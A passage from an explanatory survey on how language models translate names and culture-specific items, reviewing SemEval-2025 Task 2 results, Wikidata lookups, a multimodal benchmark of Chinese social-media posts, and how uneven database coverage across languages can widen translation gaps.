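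Names are a better test of missing knowledge because most have an established form. They accounted for nearly two thirds of the errors in Cultivar's hand count. Film and book titles are especially hard to guess because publishers and distributors choose them to suit their market, so a translator has to know the title or look it up. *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden* ("Young Holden") in Italian, and the film *Night at the Museum* is "The Museum Is Alive" in Korean.

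Conia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 2*, organised a competition on names that differ widely between languages. GPT-4 wrote short English questions, each about one name, such as "What year was The Great Gatsby published?" Native speakers translated them into ten languages and listed the acceptable forms of each name. The organisers then scored name accuracy as

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ I(eᵢ ∈ Eᵢ)

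Here N is the number of names, eᵢ is the form a system used for name i, and Eᵢ is the list of accepted forms. I is 1 if the form is on the list and 0 if it isn't, so the result is simply the share of names that are right. The final score is the harmonic mean of this accuracy and COMET:

final score = 2 × COMET × accuracy ÷ (COMET + accuracy)

The harmonic mean penalises a system that does badly on either measure. A COMET score of 85 and a name accuracy of 35 give a final score of 50, whereas their ordinary average is 60.

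*Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 models translated about 5,080 of these questions from English into Korean without being given the names. Two bilingual annotators also checked 50 translations from each model. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | COMET | Names correct | Translations correct, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.9 | 48.3% | 38% |
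| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 39.7% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 39.5% | 40% |
| o1 | 92.0 | 37.5% | 52% |
| Grok 2 | 91.4 | 35.1% | 58% |
| NLLB-200 | 89.0 | 16.6% | 14% |

COMET is a poor measure of how accurately systems translate names, as it was for the culture-specific items in CulT-Eval. NLLB's COMET score is only two points below Gemini's, although NLLB got a third as many names right.

The human ranking differs from the ranking by names because people judged the whole translation. They found errors in 459 of the 650 translations. Of these, 266 had a wrong name and 308 had what the researchers call an incorrect response, such as an answer to the question instead of a translation; some translations had both errors. Supplying the correct name would not stop a model from answering the question.

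Accuracy also varied by the kind of name. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 8% for book series, 16% for television series, 18% for films and 36% for food. Reported accuracy for plants was higher, at 66%, but the scores imply that only 11 questions were about plants. o1 also did better on more famous names, getting 53% right among those with the most-read Wikipedia pages and 32% among those with the least-read.

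No simple rule would have fixed these errors. The review site Rotten Tomatoes keeps its English sound in Korean, and a literal translation would refer to spoiled fruit. *Night at the Museum* has a new Korean title that neither copies the sound nor translates the words.

### What looking up the name adds

In *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the name and a short description from the relevant Wikidata entry. The organisers supplied the entry's identification number with each question, so the team did not have to find the entry themselves.

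| Target language | Names correct, GPT-4o alone | Names correct, with Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 48.0% | 90.6% |
| Korean | 34.7% | 89.8% |
| Chinese | 34.9% | 78.1% |
| Thai | 21.8% | 91.1% |
| Average of all ten | 39.4% | 88.3% |

Thai rose from the lowest accuracy of the ten languages to the third highest. GPT-4o's disadvantage in Thai on this test therefore seems to come mostly from lacking the right names, which better Thai grammar wouldn't have supplied.

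The comparison overstates the benefit of the lookup for two reasons. The longer prompt also contained worked examples and an instruction to translate names accurately. And the people who wrote the reference translations had seen the Wikidata names as hints, so the lookup drew on one of the sources they used.

Even so, about one name in nine was still wrong. In a question about the Soviet song known in English as "White Army, Black Baron", GPT-4o was given the Korean title from Wikidata, "The Red Army Is the Strongest", but translated the English title word for word instead. The supplied title named the opposite army, so it could easily have looked like a mistake.

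Lee, Ryu and colleagues addressed this by having GPT-4o score its own translation and revise it up to twice. This corrected the song title but raised average name accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 88.5%. Supplying the names produced nearly all of their gain in name accuracy.

The other teams using the identification numbers reached a similar limit. The best system, a version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra training, got 89.1% of names right. According to Conia and colleagues, the remaining errors occurred because systems sometimes did not use a supplied name that differed greatly from the English, and sometimes failed to fit the name into the grammar of the sentence.

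Without the identification numbers, the best result was 77.1%. That team's program compared runs of words in the question with a database of names, then made the matching name more likely as the model wrote the translation. Another team's GPT-4o system got 45.3% of names right without the numbers.

Training a model on names is an alternative to looking them up, but it worked badly in the one case described here. *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas, 2025) trained MarianMT, a small translation model, using 240,432 pairs of names from Wikidata. The model got 24.6% of the Spanish names right, about half of what GPT-4o managed with no help. A larger model might learn more from the same list, but a lookup is easier to update when a new film comes out.

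### Seeing, linking and expressing

Sometimes the missing fact is in a picture. *Danfan* (单反) usually means a single-lens reflex camera in Chinese, but in a post with a tennis photo it means a one-handed backhand. In *Beyond Words Alone* (October 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues collected 498 posts from Chinese social media to test how well models use such pictures when translating into English.

A third of the posts need only the picture, like the one about tennis. Another third need only cultural knowledge, such as knowing that *bilei* (避雷), literally "avoid lightning", is a warning against a bad product. The rest need both. In one of these, the writer jokes about being a chubby homebody starting "rehab", and only the photo shows whether this means exercise or recovery from an injury.

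The researchers tested 17 model configurations, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3 and several Qwen3.5 models. A model judge scored each translation from 0 to 3. The judge always had a human description of the picture, even when the translating model did not, so that it could recognise correct details from the picture. The table shows averages for Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Qwen3.5 models, which also translated with a random picture or a human description.

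| Added to the text | Posts that need the picture | Posts that need cultural knowledge | Posts that need both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.95 | 2.19 | 1.79 |
| A random picture | 1.94 | 2.12 | 1.71 |
| The real picture | 2.24 | 2.22 | 2.02 |
| A human description | 2.32 | 2.25 | 2.04 |

A random picture didn't help, so the benefit comes from what the real one contains. On posts that need the picture, the real picture gave about 80% of the gain from a human description, which suggests that models sometimes miss a detail that a person would see. The gap varies by model. Gemini did as well with the picture (2.45) as with the description (2.44), while Qwen3.5-35B did clearly better with the description (2.16 against 2.01).

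Comparing the conditions can also locate the failure in a single post. Li and colleagues give three examples, all from Gemini 3.1 Pro:

- **Seeing:** a post refers to keyboard keycaps as "little yellow hats". With the picture, Gemini wrote "little yellow caps". With the human description, it correctly wrote "little yellow keycaps", so the researchers conclude that it hadn't recognised the objects.
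- **Linking:** "this egg" refers to a strawberry-themed character called an Eggy. Gemini kept "this egg" even with the description, which suggests that it had the visual fact but didn't connect it with the phrase.
- **Expressing:** Gemini understood which part of a shoe a post described but called it a "round closed heel". An English speaker would say "rounded heel counter".

The keycap example is ambiguous because a description that names the objects as keycaps also supplies the word that the translation needs. Gemini may have failed to recognize the keyboard, or it may have recognized it and needed the description only to connect it with the "hats". Asking Gemini what the picture showed, without asking for a translation, would distinguish the two.

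The average gains also reflect how the researchers chose the posts. A post was a candidate for the picture groups only if their own judge scored a Gemini model's translation at least one point higher with the picture than without it. About 1,000 of 18,000 posts passed the automatic filters. Ordinary posts, which are not selected because a picture helped, would benefit less. The judge is also lenient, missing 44% of the translations that people considered inadequate.

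### Where supplied knowledge runs out

The SemEval results are close to a best case, because the organisers used only names that Wikidata lists in both languages. In CAMT, which didn't have this requirement, more than nine in ten of the English–Chinese items had a Chinese name in Wikidata. The share was about half for French and Spanish, roughly one in six for Hindi and Tamil, and under one in ten for Telugu. These counts come from an early version of the test, and volunteers have probably added names since.

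A lookup can also return the wrong entry. *Gulu* (咕噜) means "sweet and sour" and appears in the names of pork, chicken and fish dishes, so the closest recipe may contain the wrong meat. Such mismatches may explain why recipes did not help with concrete dish names. In the SemEval task, Singh, Goyal and Tiwary (2025), in *silp_nlp at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, found that the benefit of information about names depended heavily on how well their software recognised the names. Random pictures lowered the scores of posts that need cultural knowledge, so irrelevant material may do harm.

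The uneven coverage has a further consequence for translation bias. Suppose that a model gets 40% of names right in both Chinese and Telugu, and 90% when it has the correct name. If the database covers 92% of the Chinese names and 9% of the Telugu ones, the new accuracies are

Chinese: 0.92 × 90% + 0.08 × 40% = 86%

Telugu: 0.09 × 90% + 0.91 × 40% = 44.5%

Both languages gain, but a model that had treated them equally now has a gap of more than 40 points between them. In the SemEval test, where every name had an entry, the same kind of lookup nearly closed the gap between Thai and Spanish. Whether supplied knowledge reduces or increases bias therefore depends on how well the database covers each language.

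An explanation can partly replace a missing name, because a model can use English text about a dish to describe it in Telugu. Yao and colleagues' results for items without a Chinese name suggest this can work, but the study tested explanations only for translation into Chinese.
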